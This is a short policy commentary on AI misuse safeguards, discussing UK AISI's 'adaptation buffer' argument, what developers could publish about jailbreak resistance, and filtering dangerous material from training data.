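UK AISI makes the best argument for accepting safeguards that only delay misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so people will eventually be able to get that ability from a model with weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on today's leading models delay this. During the delay, which some call an "adaptation buffer", defenders can use the same models to repair software or prepare for outbreaks. On this view, a fix can be worth having even if it eventually fails. But the delay helps only if people use it, and nobody knows how long it will last.

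A developer that aims to delay attackers accepts that outsiders will keep finding strategies it didn't anticipate. Anticipating attacks still matters, because the more untried attacks the existing fixes cover, the harder an attacker has to work. UK AISI's expert needed seven hours instead of 10 minutes because the easier routes no longer worked. Such a developer should publish how long skilled attackers needed, how long a successful attack went unnoticed, and whether the fix also stopped attacks that hadn't been reported. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some figures on the first, but few on the other two.

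Developers could also limit the damage without predicting attacks by keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data, because no jailbreak can extract knowledge the model never acquired. UK AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can prevent dangerous abilities while preserving useful ones, though it is unclear how precisely this works in practice. Filtering training data seems more promising for biological weapons than for hacking, because a model has to be able to find a security flaw to repair it.
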